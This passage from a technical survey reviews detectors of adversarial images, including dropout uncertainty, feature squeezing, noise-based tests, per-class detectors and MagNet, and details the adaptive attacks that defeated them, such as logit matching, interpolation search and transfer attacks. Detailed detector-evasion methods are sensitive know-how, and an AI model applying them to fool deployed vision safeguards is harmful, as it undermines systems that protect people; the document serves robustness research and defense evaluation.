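
Under this attack, k-NN did little better than guessing on two of the four models, so the results don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' description of GeoDetect as robust for k-NN. LID did better on most of the models, perhaps because its gradient is misleading, as Athalye and colleagues had found. On the transformer version of CLIP, however, its AUC was 31.6%, which means that adversarial images usually scored as less suspicious than clean ones.

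The attack may also not have been as strong as possible. For one attack on ALBEF's combined image and text features, adding the penalty for LID raised the AUC from 74.3% to 89.8%. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use the ordinary attack instead, so a well-designed joint attack should never be easier to detect. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that GeoDetect also remained robust against selective descent, but they also called the results in the table robust.

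## Detectors that check whether the prediction is stable

The last family of detectors runs the classifier several times, with slight changes to the image or the network, and rejects the image if the answers disagree. An ordinary photograph usually keeps its label after blurring or the addition of faint noise, but an adversarial image may not. Many attacks stop just past a decision boundary, where a small random change can restore the original label. Adversarial images also stay close to their originals. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found that images made by PGD with ε at 8/255 were about 13 times closer to their originals than to the nearest other image in the dataset.

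Li and Li, who proposed the detector based on principal components of inner layers, also suggested blurring each image before classifying it, by replacing every pixel with the average of its 3-by-3 neighborhood. Carlini and Wagner found that blurring undid 80% of low-confidence C&W examples, and that high-confidence examples needed about three times the distortion to survive it. Averaging neighboring pixels is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it and the classifier as one network. Attacking that network took no more distortion than attacking the original classifier.

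### Dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues, who proposed the kernel density detector, also proposed the dropout detector, which alters the network instead of the image. It runs image x through L versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and computes

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵢ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σ Fᵢ(x) ‖²,

where Fᵢ(x) is the list of class probabilities from the i-th network. U is the variance of the probabilities, added up over the classes, and it is zero if every network gives the same answer. Carlini and Wagner used 30 networks and a threshold of 0.02, which is strict. If 29 networks are certain that the image shows a cat and one is certain that it shows a dog, U is 0.064, and the detector rejects the image.

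The detector did well against C&W attacks that weren't designed to evade it, catching 75% of them on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Most detectors do worse on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, than on MNIST.

The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack, so anyone who stopped there could have reported that it was fairly robust. Their second attack averaged the C&W loss over a set of dropout networks and fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. It didn't need to lower U directly, because U is small whenever the networks agree confidently.

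The attack did need much more distortion. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is almost enough for people to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner tested ten defenses and considered only dropout "not completely broken".

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing in 2017. It alters the image in fixed ways that shouldn't affect what it shows, such as reducing the number of brightness levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbors. For each alteration, the detector adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, and it uses the largest total as its score. If an alteration lowers "dog" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises "cat" from 0.1 to 0.7, its total is 1.2.

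The squeezing detector had mixed results even against attacks that ignored it. According to Roth and colleagues, its designers reported that it caught every C&W example on CIFAR-10 but only 55% of PGD examples, at a false-positive rate below 5%. They suspected that squeezing works better against smaller changes. Later ImageNet tests in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) fit that explanation, since the detector caught 30% of C&W attacks with ε at 0.03 but only 1.4% at 0.1.

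He, Wei and colleagues broke feature squeezing with an adaptive attack in 2017. Yu and colleagues later attacked it on ImageNet by adding a loss term for each alteration and using BPDA for the steps without a useful gradient. They set the threshold so that the detector rejected 20% of clean images, and it caught 0.3% of the attacks based on cross-entropy and none of those based on the C&W loss. Squeezing therefore changed the model's predictions less on the adversarial images than on clean ones. These attacks used an ε of 0.1, about three times the usual bound, which often leaves visible distortion. The results don't establish how well the detector would do against smaller changes.

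### A test with random noise

Roth and colleagues used noise in a subtler way. Instead of checking whether noise changes the label, they measured which other class the noise favors. Let y be the predicted class, i any other class, z the logits and δ random noise. The test computes

D(i) = average over δ of [ z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)ᵧ ] − [ z(x)ᵢ − z(x)ᵧ ].

D(i) is high if noise raises the score of class i relative to that of the predicted class. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector standardizes D(i) for each pair, using its values on clean images. It rejects the image if any standardized D(i) exceeds the threshold for its pair.

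Roth and colleagues expected noise to partly undo an attack and move the logits back toward the true class. If so, the test can also indicate the correct label. On CIFAR-10, a small classifier trained on these statistics labeled 92.7% of PGD examples correctly. The detector caught 99.1% of PGD examples while rejecting only 0.2% of clean images.

Roth and colleagues used a joint attack that averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. Their detector still caught 71.4% of the resulting images at a false-positive rate of 4.5%, and they concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defense could not evade it.

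Tramèr and colleagues explained why that attack had mostly failed by splitting the statistic into two terms:

- s₁ = average over δ of [ z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)ᵧ ], which is high if the prediction is unstable under noise;
- s₂ = z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ, which is high if the classifier is very confident without noise.

The image passes if s₁ + s₂ is low for every class i. The table gives invented logits for four images that the classifier labels "dog", with "cat" as the other class. The threshold in this example is 3.

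| Image | Dog and cat logits | Average logits with noise | s₁ | s₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a dog | 8 and 2 | 7 and 2 | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Cat altered by a low-confidence C&W attack | 5.1 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Cat altered by PGD | 30 and 2 | 20 and 6 | −14 | 28 | 14 |
| Cat altered by PGD averaged over noise | 30 and 2 | 24 and 3 | −21 | 28 | 7 |

The C&W example is barely across the decision boundary, so the classifier's confidence is normal, but adding noise changes the label back to cat. PGD keeps modifying the image after the label changes, which makes the classifier abnormally confident. Noise then lowers that confidence, and the test detects the drop even though the label stays the same. Averaging over noise during the attack makes the prediction more stable, but the attack still optimizes for higher confidence. To evade detection, an attack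 must therefore produce an image whose prediction is at least as stable as that of a typical clean image, with confidence that is no higher.

### Matching the logits of a clean image

One way to get ordinary confidence is to copy it from an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimize

‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖².

As with copying a photograph's features, an exact match gives x′ the same label as xₜ. It also gives x′ the same s₂ as xₜ for every class. Ordinary attacks make the target class's logit as high as possible, whereas this attack also penalizes a logit that is too high.

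On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255, the attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more compute-intensive version, which uses ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. It probably did worse because ten tests raise more false alarms than one, so each needs a more lenient threshold.

Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching loss over random noise, so that the noisy copies also had logits close to xₜ's. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the false-positive rate. This makes sense because if the logits match with and without noise, s₁ is exactly −s₂ and their sum is zero. In the table's example, the matched image would have logits of 8 and 2 both times and score 0, while the real photograph of a dog scores 1.

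Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack. They aimed for the average logits of clean images in the target class rather than those of a single image, with separate averages for noisy and noise-free copies. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes an image's logits with and without noise as input and can learn any pattern in them. The table gives the detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 5%, for one of the four noise levels they tried.

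| Detector | C&W attack | C&W attack averaged over noise | Logit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues' test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Neural network reading the same logits | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

The middle column shows that averaging over noise does not make the logits look normal. It halved the original test's detection rate, but the neural network still caught almost all of the images. At the other noise levels, averaging was even less effective against the original test, which caught between 52% and 88% of the images. Logit matching worked against both detectors at every noise level.

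Matching also works on features from earlier in a network. Tramèr and colleagues used it against a defense that classifies images with a generative model and rejects those with unusual class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the generative model's only input is the features that an ordinary network extracts from the image. They matched these features to those of a clean image from another class, which fooled the classifier and the detector every time without having to attack the generative model.

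Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to fail if the noise test protects an adversarially trained classifier, because earlier work found that matching another image's logits is hard on such classifiers. They leave open whether a different attack would succeed.

### What randomness adds

Attackers had to distort CIFAR-10 images about five times as much to evade dropout, while the noise test's detection rate fell to zero. These results may differ less than they seem to, because the two attacks measured success differently. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that works, while Tramèr and colleagues tested only whether a change within 8/255 is enough. An L2 distortion of 1.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about five brightness steps out of 255. Real perturbations are less even, but many with the same L2 distortion would fit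 within the usual bound of eight steps. Dropout might therefore have failed completely in a test with a fixed bound, and the noise test might also increase the smallest distortion that works.

Randomness increases the distortion an attack needs because the attacker doesn't know which version of the network the detector will use, and so has to fool nearly all of them. This is much like transferring an adversarial example to an unfamiliar network. Carlini and Wagner estimated that a CIFAR-10 example needs about four times as much distortion to transfer as to fool a known network, which would account for most of dropout's effect. They considered randomization the most promising direction for research, particularly if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring.

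Random choices can also help an attacker who is able to try again. If a detector has a 60% chance of catching an image and makes a fresh random choice each time, an attacker who submits the image five times has a 92% chance of getting it through at least once. The generative classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was so random that it mislabeled even an unaltered MNIST digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep submitting the original image until the classifier made a mistake.

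The defender can reduce this variation by averaging over more random draws, but each draw requires another run of the network. The noise test with ten kinds of noise already needs thousands of runs per image. Averaging also makes the detector's score more predictable, which makes it easier for an attacker to optimize against.

### Requiring an image to be stable and easy to attack

An attacker who makes an image withstand noise usually pushes it deep into the target class's region. Yu and colleagues tried to base a second test on this. They pointed out that random noise rarely changes a clean image's label, but a deliberate attack changes it quickly. Their detector checks for both properties.

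1. Add random noise to the image, and reject it if the class probabilities change too much.
2. Attack the image with gradient steps, and reject it if the label takes too many steps to change.

The detector runs the second test once toward a random target class and once toward any other class. Roth and colleagues measured a mean L2 distance to the nearest decision boundary of 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for adversarial ones, which gives the idea some support.

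Yu and colleagues tested the detector with a joint attack that summed four losses, one for fooling the classifier and three for passing the tests. On ImageNet, evading one test did make another harder to evade. When the attack used cross-entropy and a low learning rate, the noise test alone caught 59% of the images and the targeted step test caught 21%. With a learning rate ten times higher, the noise test caught 7% and the step test 72%. The full detector caught at least 49% in every setting, with ε at 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 20%. Feature squeezing had done far worse against the joint attack designed for it, but rejecting a fifth of clean images is a serious drawback. The detector also took about five seconds per clean image, mostly because it had to attack each one.

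Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could minimize four losses at once, especially when three of them had no separate weights. They were also suspicious of the gap between the attack's 32% success rate with the C&W loss and its 8.5% rate with cross-entropy. The two rates usually differ by a few percentage points at most.

The cause was a missing sign operation in Yu and colleagues' code for L∞ PGD. The code used the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the size of the gradient mattered. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be as large as 1 when the classifier is undecided, but 10⁻⁵ or smaller when it is confident, so the attack could get stuck on images with confident predictions.

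The detector's own attack also left out the sign operation, which undermines the second test. The number of steps is meant to show how far an image is from a decision boundary, but without the sign operation, an image close to the boundary can need many steps just because the loss around it is flat. This probably explains why Yu and colleagues reported that the classifier on CIFAR-10 was so confident about clean images that the untargeted step test became useless. They said they had left out the sign on purpose when they spoke to Tramèr and colleagues, who think the detector would probably have worked better with it.

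Their own attack avoided the four losses. It first uses ordinary PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial image x′, and then considers mixtures of x′ and the original image x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x.

When α is 1, the mixture is x′, which withstands noise but may be too far from the boundary. Lowering α moves the mixture toward the original and closer to the boundary, until noise starts to change its label. The attack uses a binary search to look for a mixture between these extremes that passes both tests.

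1. Start with a range for α from 0 to 1, and test the mixture at the midpoint.
2. If it withstands noise but takes too many steps to attack, it is too far from the boundary, so keep the lower half of the range.
3. If it is easy to attack but does not withstand noise, it is too close to the boundary, so keep the upper half.
4. If it passes both tests, stop. If it fails both, start again with a new x′.

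The published description swaps the updates in steps 2 and 3, which would move the mixture the wrong way. The search also has to check the label, because the original image should pass both tests.

Tramèr and colleagues had first tried 1,000 values of α for each image, which took several minutes and sometimes failed because the right value was below 0.0001. The binary search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks. The search needs only the results of the two tests, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient through the detector's attack. Adversarial images can therefore withstand noise and also lie near a boundary, and the conflict that Yu and colleagues observed came largely from how their attack searched.

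### Comparing two classifiers

The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (Tian et al., 2021) checks whether two similar classifiers agree. Tian and colleagues conjectured that adversarial images tend to lie near sharply curved parts of a decision boundary, while clean images lie farther from them. If so, changing the boundary slightly should change the prediction for an adversarial image more than for a clean one.

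To change the boundary, Tian and colleagues trained a second classifier with the same structure as the first but with a wavelet transform in front. A wavelet transform separates an image's coarse shapes from its fine detail, and the added layer learns how much weight to give each. The detector subtracts the second classifier's probabilities from the first's, class by class, and uses the differences to classify the image as adversarial or clean. They reported an AUC of at least 95% against each attack they tried.

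According to Bryniarski and colleagues, those results implied that attacks with an ε of 0.01 would succeed at most 9% of the time. Using the designers' code and trained models, they reached an SR@5 of 93% with orthogonal descent and 91% with selective descent. Both methods reached 100% at an ε of 0.031. When the threshold was low enough to reject half of all clean images, orthogonal descent succeeded 77% of the time at the smaller ε, and selective descent 49%.

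The detector may be easy to evade because it accepts any image on which the two classifiers agree, even if they agree on a wrong label. If both give "dog" the same probability for an altered image of a cat, the detector has no difference to measure. The two classifiers have the same structure and task, so an image that fools one is already likely to come close to fooling the other. And since the second classifier is fixed, the attacker can optimize against it directly instead of trying to fool many random versions.

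### Response profiles of vision-language models

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) combines stability with other measurements. Its detector uses a model similar to CLIP to score how well each image matches 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It summarizes the scores in 43 numbers, which describe how strongly the image matches each category, whether related prompts get similar scores, and how far the scores are from those of clean images. It also slightly shifts the image, blurs it or changes its contrast, and measures how much the scores change. A small neural network uses the 43 numbers to classify the image as adversarial or clean.

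The stability measurements helped more than any other addition. In a test on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks, the category scores alone caught 74% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding the two stability measurements raised this to 88%, and the full detector caught 93%. Most of the extra computing time comes from the altered copies, because the detector runs the image encoder four times instead of once.

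Vashagh and Razavi-Far then tested the detector with joint attacks. The table gives the AUC for ordinary attacks and joint attacks on models with the same type of image encoder. STL-10 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with larger images. The flow attack bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values one by one.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
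| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 99.6% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| STL-10 | C&W | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| STL-10 | Flow | 99.5% | 84.1% |

The mean AUC under joint attack was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. Feature-distance detectors did worse when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked them the same way, with means of 66% to 69% on CIFAR-10 and 65% to 75% on STL-10. But an AUC near 80% is too low to stop most attacks. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 79.3% would catch about 31% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

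The true figure could be even lower if the joint attack was weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report which loss it used, how many steps it took or how often it fooled the classifier. Most of the 43 numbers vary smoothly with the image, and the detector uses only a few weak alterations, so an attacker could include all of them in the search. An obvious next test would be an attack that matches the prompt scores of a clean image from another class, both before and after those alterations.

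## Detectors trained against attacks on themselves

A joint attack produces images unlike those in the detector's training data, so the obvious response is to add them to that data. But the attacker can then attack the retrained detector and find different images. The defender therefore has to repeat the attack throughout training, always against the current version of the detector. If D is the detector, training chooses its parameters to

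minimize the average of [ loss(D(x), "clean") + max over δ of loss(D(x + δ), "adversarial") ],

where δ is any change within ε. The maximum is the attack, which looks for the change that best hides x + δ from the detector. The minimization is ordinary training, which makes that attack less successful. This is adversarial training applied to a detector instead of a classifier.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so in practice training approximates it with PGD or a similar search. The detector then learns only from the images that the search finds. If the search is weak, the detector may learn to withstand little besides that search, and testing with the same attack won't reveal the problem. A useful test needs a stronger attack than the one used in training.

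### Detector-aware training in 2017

Metzen and colleagues built a detector that uses the classifier's inner features. After breaking it with a joint attack on the classifier and detector, they trained it against that attack. In each training batch, they altered each image with a probability of one half. They drew σ, the attack's weight on the detector's loss, at random between 0 and 1. Because the attack used the current detector's gradient, the same photograph produced a different adversarial image each time it came up. They saw a risk that training would not converge, since the detector and attack kept changing in response to each other, but it converged without much tuning.

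The new detector was more than 70% accurate on a mixture of clean images and successful attacks at all eleven values of σ, including the two at which the original had failed. But the test attack was the same kind as the training attack, and its bound was only an eighth of the usual one.

Metzen and colleagues offered two explanations for the improvement. Training might leave fewer images that fool both networks, or it might scatter those images so irregularly that a gradient search has trouble finding them. In the second case, a better search would still succeed. Their test could not distinguish between the two explanations, and neither could Carlini and Wagner's attack later that year, because the version of the detector they rebuilt and broke had only ordinary training.

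### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, split the task among several detectors, one for each class. The dog detector, for example, only has to separate real photographs of dogs from other images that someone has altered to pass as dogs. With hₖ as the detector for class k, training minimizes

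average over x in class k of loss(hₖ(x), 1) + average over x in other classes of [ max over δ of loss(hₖ(x + δ), 0) ].

The method is asymmetrical because the attack alters only the images from other classes. The dog detector trains on unaltered images of dogs, labeled 1, and on images of cats and trucks, labeled 0, that PGD has altered to raise the detector's score.

This also simplifies the training attack, which only has to fool the dog detector. A real attacker needs a joint attack that fools the classifier too. Dropping that requirement can't make the attack harder, so the largest loss in training is at least as large as the largest loss a joint attack could cause. A detector that withstood every attack on it alone would therefore also withstand every joint attack.

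On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained detectors against PGD attacks with 40 steps and an ε of 8/255. They then tested individual detectors against much stronger attacks, with up to 500 steps. The AUC fell only from 92.3% to 92.0% for the first detector and from 95.5% to 95.0% for the second.

They combined the detectors in two ways.

- **Integrated classifier:** an ordinary classifier chooses the label, and the system rejects the image if that label's detector gives it a score below a threshold.
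- **Generative classifier:** there is no separate classifier. The label is the class whose detector gives the highest score, and the system rejects the image if even that score is below the threshold.

Yin and colleagues reported that evading the generative version on CIFAR-10 required a mean L2 distortion of 1.5, compared with the 1.1 that Carlini and Wagner needed against dropout. The attacked images also often took on visible features of the target class, which suggests that the attack had to change what the image showed.

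Tramèr and colleagues chose to re-examine this defense partly because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The detectors were ordinary networks with usable gradients, and the designers had built a joint attack against their own system. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to hold.

### A loss that can rise without the attack succeeding

The weak point was the loss in the designers' attack. Against the integrated classifier, the attack first pushed the classifier away from the correct label y. Once the label had changed, it raised

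max{ hᵢ(x′) : i ≠ y },

the highest score from any detector other than the correct one. But the system consults only the detector for the label that the classifier gives.

Suppose the classifier labels an altered cat "dog", the dog detector's score is −3, the truck detector's is −1 and the threshold is 0. The attack targets the truck detector because its score is higher. If the attack raises the truck score to 4, the loss improves from −1 to 4, but the system still rejects the image because the dog score is still −3.

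The attack on the generative classifier raised the same quantity from the start, but raising it can fail in another way. If the cat detector's score is 5 and the dog detector's is 1, adding 4 to both raises the loss from 1 to 5 without changing the label.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end with an image that fails as an attack. This problem differs from that of the joint attack on local intrinsic dimensionality, which failed because its search got stuck.

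Yin and colleagues first tried Carlini and Wagner's combined function as their loss, but the search tended to stall, with the classifier's label switching back and forth while the detectors' scores stayed low. Against the generative classifier, their own loss also worked better than cross-entropy or the C&W loss. That comparison showed theirs was the best of the three losses, but couldn't show that it was good enough.

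An obvious repair is to raise the score of the detector for whatever label the classifier currently gives. Tramèr and colleagues rejected this too, because the attack wastes its earlier work whenever the label switches from one wrong class to another. They instead fixed a target class t. With z as the classifier's logits, the attack raises

Lₜ(x′) = z(x′)ₜ − max{ z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t }

until it reaches a small margin κ, and then raises hₜ(x′), the score of the target's detector. The margin keeps the label from changing back too easily. There is no reason to go beyond it, because the system ignores how confident the classifier is. For the generative classifier, the detectors' scores take the place of the logits in Lₜ.

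The attack runs 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the best result. With ε at 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, it cut the integrated classifier's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, and the generative classifier's from 55% to 37%. The integrated version probably did worse because its classifier has no protection of its own, so a single detector has to stop each attack.

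Neither version fell to zero, but both did worse than ordinary adversarial training. Yin and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, a single network that rejects no images, labeled 47% of images correctly under attack at the same ε.

The training attack also had a weakness, because it trained the dog detector to give altered cats a low score but did not train the cat detector to keep giving them a high one. An attacker can therefore beat the generative classifier partly by lowering the correct detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues suggested training every detector on altered versions of every image.

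Tramèr and colleagues found a similar weakness in ME-Net, the defense that deletes and reconstructs pixels. Its designers had also combined it with adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues cut that version's accuracy to 32%. The same kind of network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. This is probably because the attack used in training did not average over the random deletions, so it was too weak to find the worst images.

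### Whether the remaining robustness is real

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that another attack would do much better against the class detectors, for four reasons. The defense is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking. Images that raise a detector's score look like members of its class, as they do for other robust models. The attack is also simple, which leaves less room for programming errors or wasted perturbation. Doubling the PGD steps to 200 and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

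The last reason is the most direct, but it is mainly evidence that the search had finished, not that the loss was right. Yin and colleagues' individual detectors had passed a similar check, in which using 500 steps barely changed the AUC, yet a better loss still broke much of the full system. The stronger argument is that the new loss has no obvious remaining flaw. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that any such evaluation is empirical and invite readers to look for a better attack, especially on the generative version. Certified detectors avoid this uncertainty by proving, for particular images, that no change within ε can succeed. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) credits one such detector to Sheikholeslami and colleagues.

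### Training for low confidence

A classifier can also act as its own detector if it is trained to have low confidence on adversarial images. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trains a network this way on L∞ attacks, so that a confidence threshold can reject them. The paper tests the network with seven attacks, using up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps, and changes the attacks to raise the network's confidence directly. It also tests attacks that were absent from training, such as L2 attacks and larger L∞ attacks.

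Chen and colleagues pointed out that robust accuracy with detection counts rejecting a barely altered image as a success. On MNIST with an ε of 0.4, the method rejected only 1.8% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the bound, could make it reject the image. In a self-driving car, rejecting a barely altered speed-limit sign might mean that a human has to take over, so an attacker could do harm without causing a wrong label.

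Their alternative measure counts a rejection as an error if the change to the image is at most a chosen fraction α of ε. At α = 0, which is the usual measure, the only rejections that count as errors are those of clean images. At α = 1, the system must label every altered image correctly, as if it had no detector. Plotting the results across this range shows how much of a system's robustness comes from rejecting images that have hardly changed.

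### Fortify the Guardian

In 2024, Lapid and colleagues returned to a single detector with RADAR. The detector is a standard image network that reads the pixels and outputs "clean" or "adversarial". They trained it first on ordinary PGD images and then on images from orthogonal descent, the joint attack that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. The classifier stays unchanged, so clean images get the same labels as before unless the detector rejects them.

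Before the second stage, the detectors had an AUC of 100% against ordinary PGD but close to zero against most joint attacks. Across six network designs, untargeted orthogonal descent had an average SR@5 of 84% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on both SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. After the second stage, these averages fell to 1%, 0% and 0%. Selective descent did no better than 2%. The detectors also worked well with classifiers not used in training.

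Those results depend on a test attack that was no stronger than the training attack. Both used orthogonal descent with an ε of 16/255, and selective descent is closely related. Each of the 100 steps was also large, changing a pixel value by 0.03, about half the total change allowed. Metzen and colleagues had found that their joint attack worked only with small steps.

Two of Lapid and colleagues' findings suggest that the attack failed to find some adversarial images. First, attacks generally did worse as ε grew. A larger bound allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse. SR@5 reached 17% at smaller bounds, so for at least one detector the true success rate at 16/255 must be at least 17%. Second, the attacker's loss stopped falling after a few steps and stayed high. Lapid and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, but the same thing would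 happen if the search got stuck.

They also report a robust accuracy of 99.8% at 8/255, which seems to be the share of attacks that failed. It can't be robust accuracy with detection, because that requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly, and none of their classifiers was more than 95% accurate on clean images.

### Signature-guided training

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) presents a more demanding test. Its detector is a second classifier, called a verifier, that starts as a copy of the original. The original stays fixed while the verifier learns to recover the correct labels of adversarial images.

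1. For each class, find up to 256 values in the classifier's late layers that best separate real members of the class from adversarial images targeting it. Their typical values on real images form the class's signature.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong target class and run seven PGD steps with ε at 8/255. The attack tries to make the classifier give the target label, make the verifier lose the correct one, and move the inner-layer values toward the target's signature.
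3. Train the verifier to label both the clean and the altered image correctly, and to stay close to the original classifier's probabilities on the clean one.

In use, the system no longer needs the signatures. It rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the label the classifier chose. Each label has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images, and the measured false-positive rates were 5.1% to 5.6%.

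The main tests used joint attacks with 80 steps instead of seven, and some used search methods absent from training. About 57% of the images that received the target label passed the detector on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 51% on STL-10. Simpler detectors based on confidence, Mahalanobis distance or inner-layer values let through 97% to 100% when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each one directly. When trained without joint attacks, the verifier did no better, missing 99.8% in a CIFAR-10 test.

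The signatures made detection worse. A verifier trained without them let through 51% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 57% for one trained with them, and its AUC was 83% rather than 79%. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

The tests used far more steps than training did, but each attack aimed at one preset target class. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the class detectors, and keep any image that passed. Such an attacker would therefore probably succeed on more than 57% of the photographs.

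The verifier also gave little protection against an L2 version of the C&W attack, which training had not included. About 96% of these images passed on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. The attack's L2 limit was 3.0 on all three datasets, well above the maximum of 1.74 that the training bound allows on a CIFAR-10 image. STL-10 images have more pixels, so the same L2 distance allows less change per pixel.

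## Attackers who do not know the detector's parameters

Most of the attacks described so far use the detector's gradient. A company that runs its detector on its own servers can object that real attackers have no access to this gradient. That objection matters only if attacks are much harder without it, and researchers have measured the difference.

### Attacking a substitute

Carlini and Wagner tested this in 2017 on several of the detectors they had broken.

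1. Split the training data in half, with one half for the attacker and one for the defender.
2. Train a classifier and detector on each half, using the same method.
3. Run the white-box attack on the attacker's copy.
4. Submit the resulting images to the defender's copy and count how many succeed.

If the classifier and detector are separate networks, the attacker also gets the defender's classifier, so the test measures only the benefit of hiding the detector.

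Grosse and colleagues' detector adds an extra class for adversarial images. Attacks transferred to it 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 5.3. They transferred equally often to a classifier with no detector, with a distortion of 5.1, so the detector increased the distortion needed by only 4%. Hiding the parameters increased it much more, since a white-box attacker needed only 2.26. But hiding them protects an ordinary classifier just as well, so this isn't a benefit of the detector. The attacks were also visible, because people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at a distortion of about 3.8.

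Against Metzen and colleagues' detector, which takes the classifier's inner features as input, 84% of low-confidence examples transferred. High-confidence examples had 28% more distortion and transferred 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner say the dataset was MNIST, but this may be a mistake, because their other tests of this detector used CIFAR-10.

Against the dropout detector, 90% of attacks transferred, and allowing 15% more distortion raised the rate to 98%. The rate is high because the white-box attack already has to fool many random versions of the network.

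For the kernel density detector, the defender used 95% of the training images, and the attacker estimated the density from the remaining 5%. The attack still succeeded, with no more distortion than the white-box version. This is plausible because the density is an average over many training images, so a different sample gives a similar average.

These experiments gave the attacker an advantage, because both sides used the same design and had data from the same source. A real attacker may have to guess the design and collect other data. The experiments show that hiding only the parameters gives little protection.

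### MagNet's secret autoencoders

Meng (2017) accepted that a white-box attacker would win and designed *MagNet* to rely on secrecy instead. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should reproduce other clean images accurately and adversarial images less accurately.

- **Detector:** it rejects an image x if the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖ is too large, where AE(x) is the autoencoder's output. On CIFAR-10, it also rejects x if the classifier's probabilities for x and AE(x) differ too much.
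- **Reformer:** it gives the classifier AE(x) instead of x, which should remove small perturbations.

Meng proposed training many autoencoders and choosing one at random for each session, or even for each image. The choice would be kept secret, like a key in cryptography. The training loss rewarded differences between the autoencoders' outputs, so that an image that fooled one would be less likely to fool the rest.

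Meng tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders. A C&W attack on one of them reduced accuracy to about zero when MagNet used that autoencoder, but accuracy stayed above 90% with any of the other seven. When MagNet chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%, as expected from a one-in-eight chance of choosing the attacked one.

This was a weak test because the attack targeted only one autoencoder and used κ = 0, so its images were unlikely to transfer. Meng had pointed out that a capable attacker would need images that work on every autoencoder, but didn't try to make any.

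Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did try. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, all different from the defender's 16, and searched for a single image that fooled all 32:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 ).

Here Rⱼ(x′) is the output of the j-th reformer, ℓ is the C&W loss on the classifier's logits, Dⱼ is the j-th detector's score and τⱼ is its threshold. To leave a margin for transfer, the attacker set κ to 1 and used stricter copies of the defender's detectors. The copies rejected 1% of clean images and the defender's detectors rejected 0.1%, so an image that passed the copies would probably pass the defender's detectors too.

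The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The mean distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner hadn't tuned the attack's settings.

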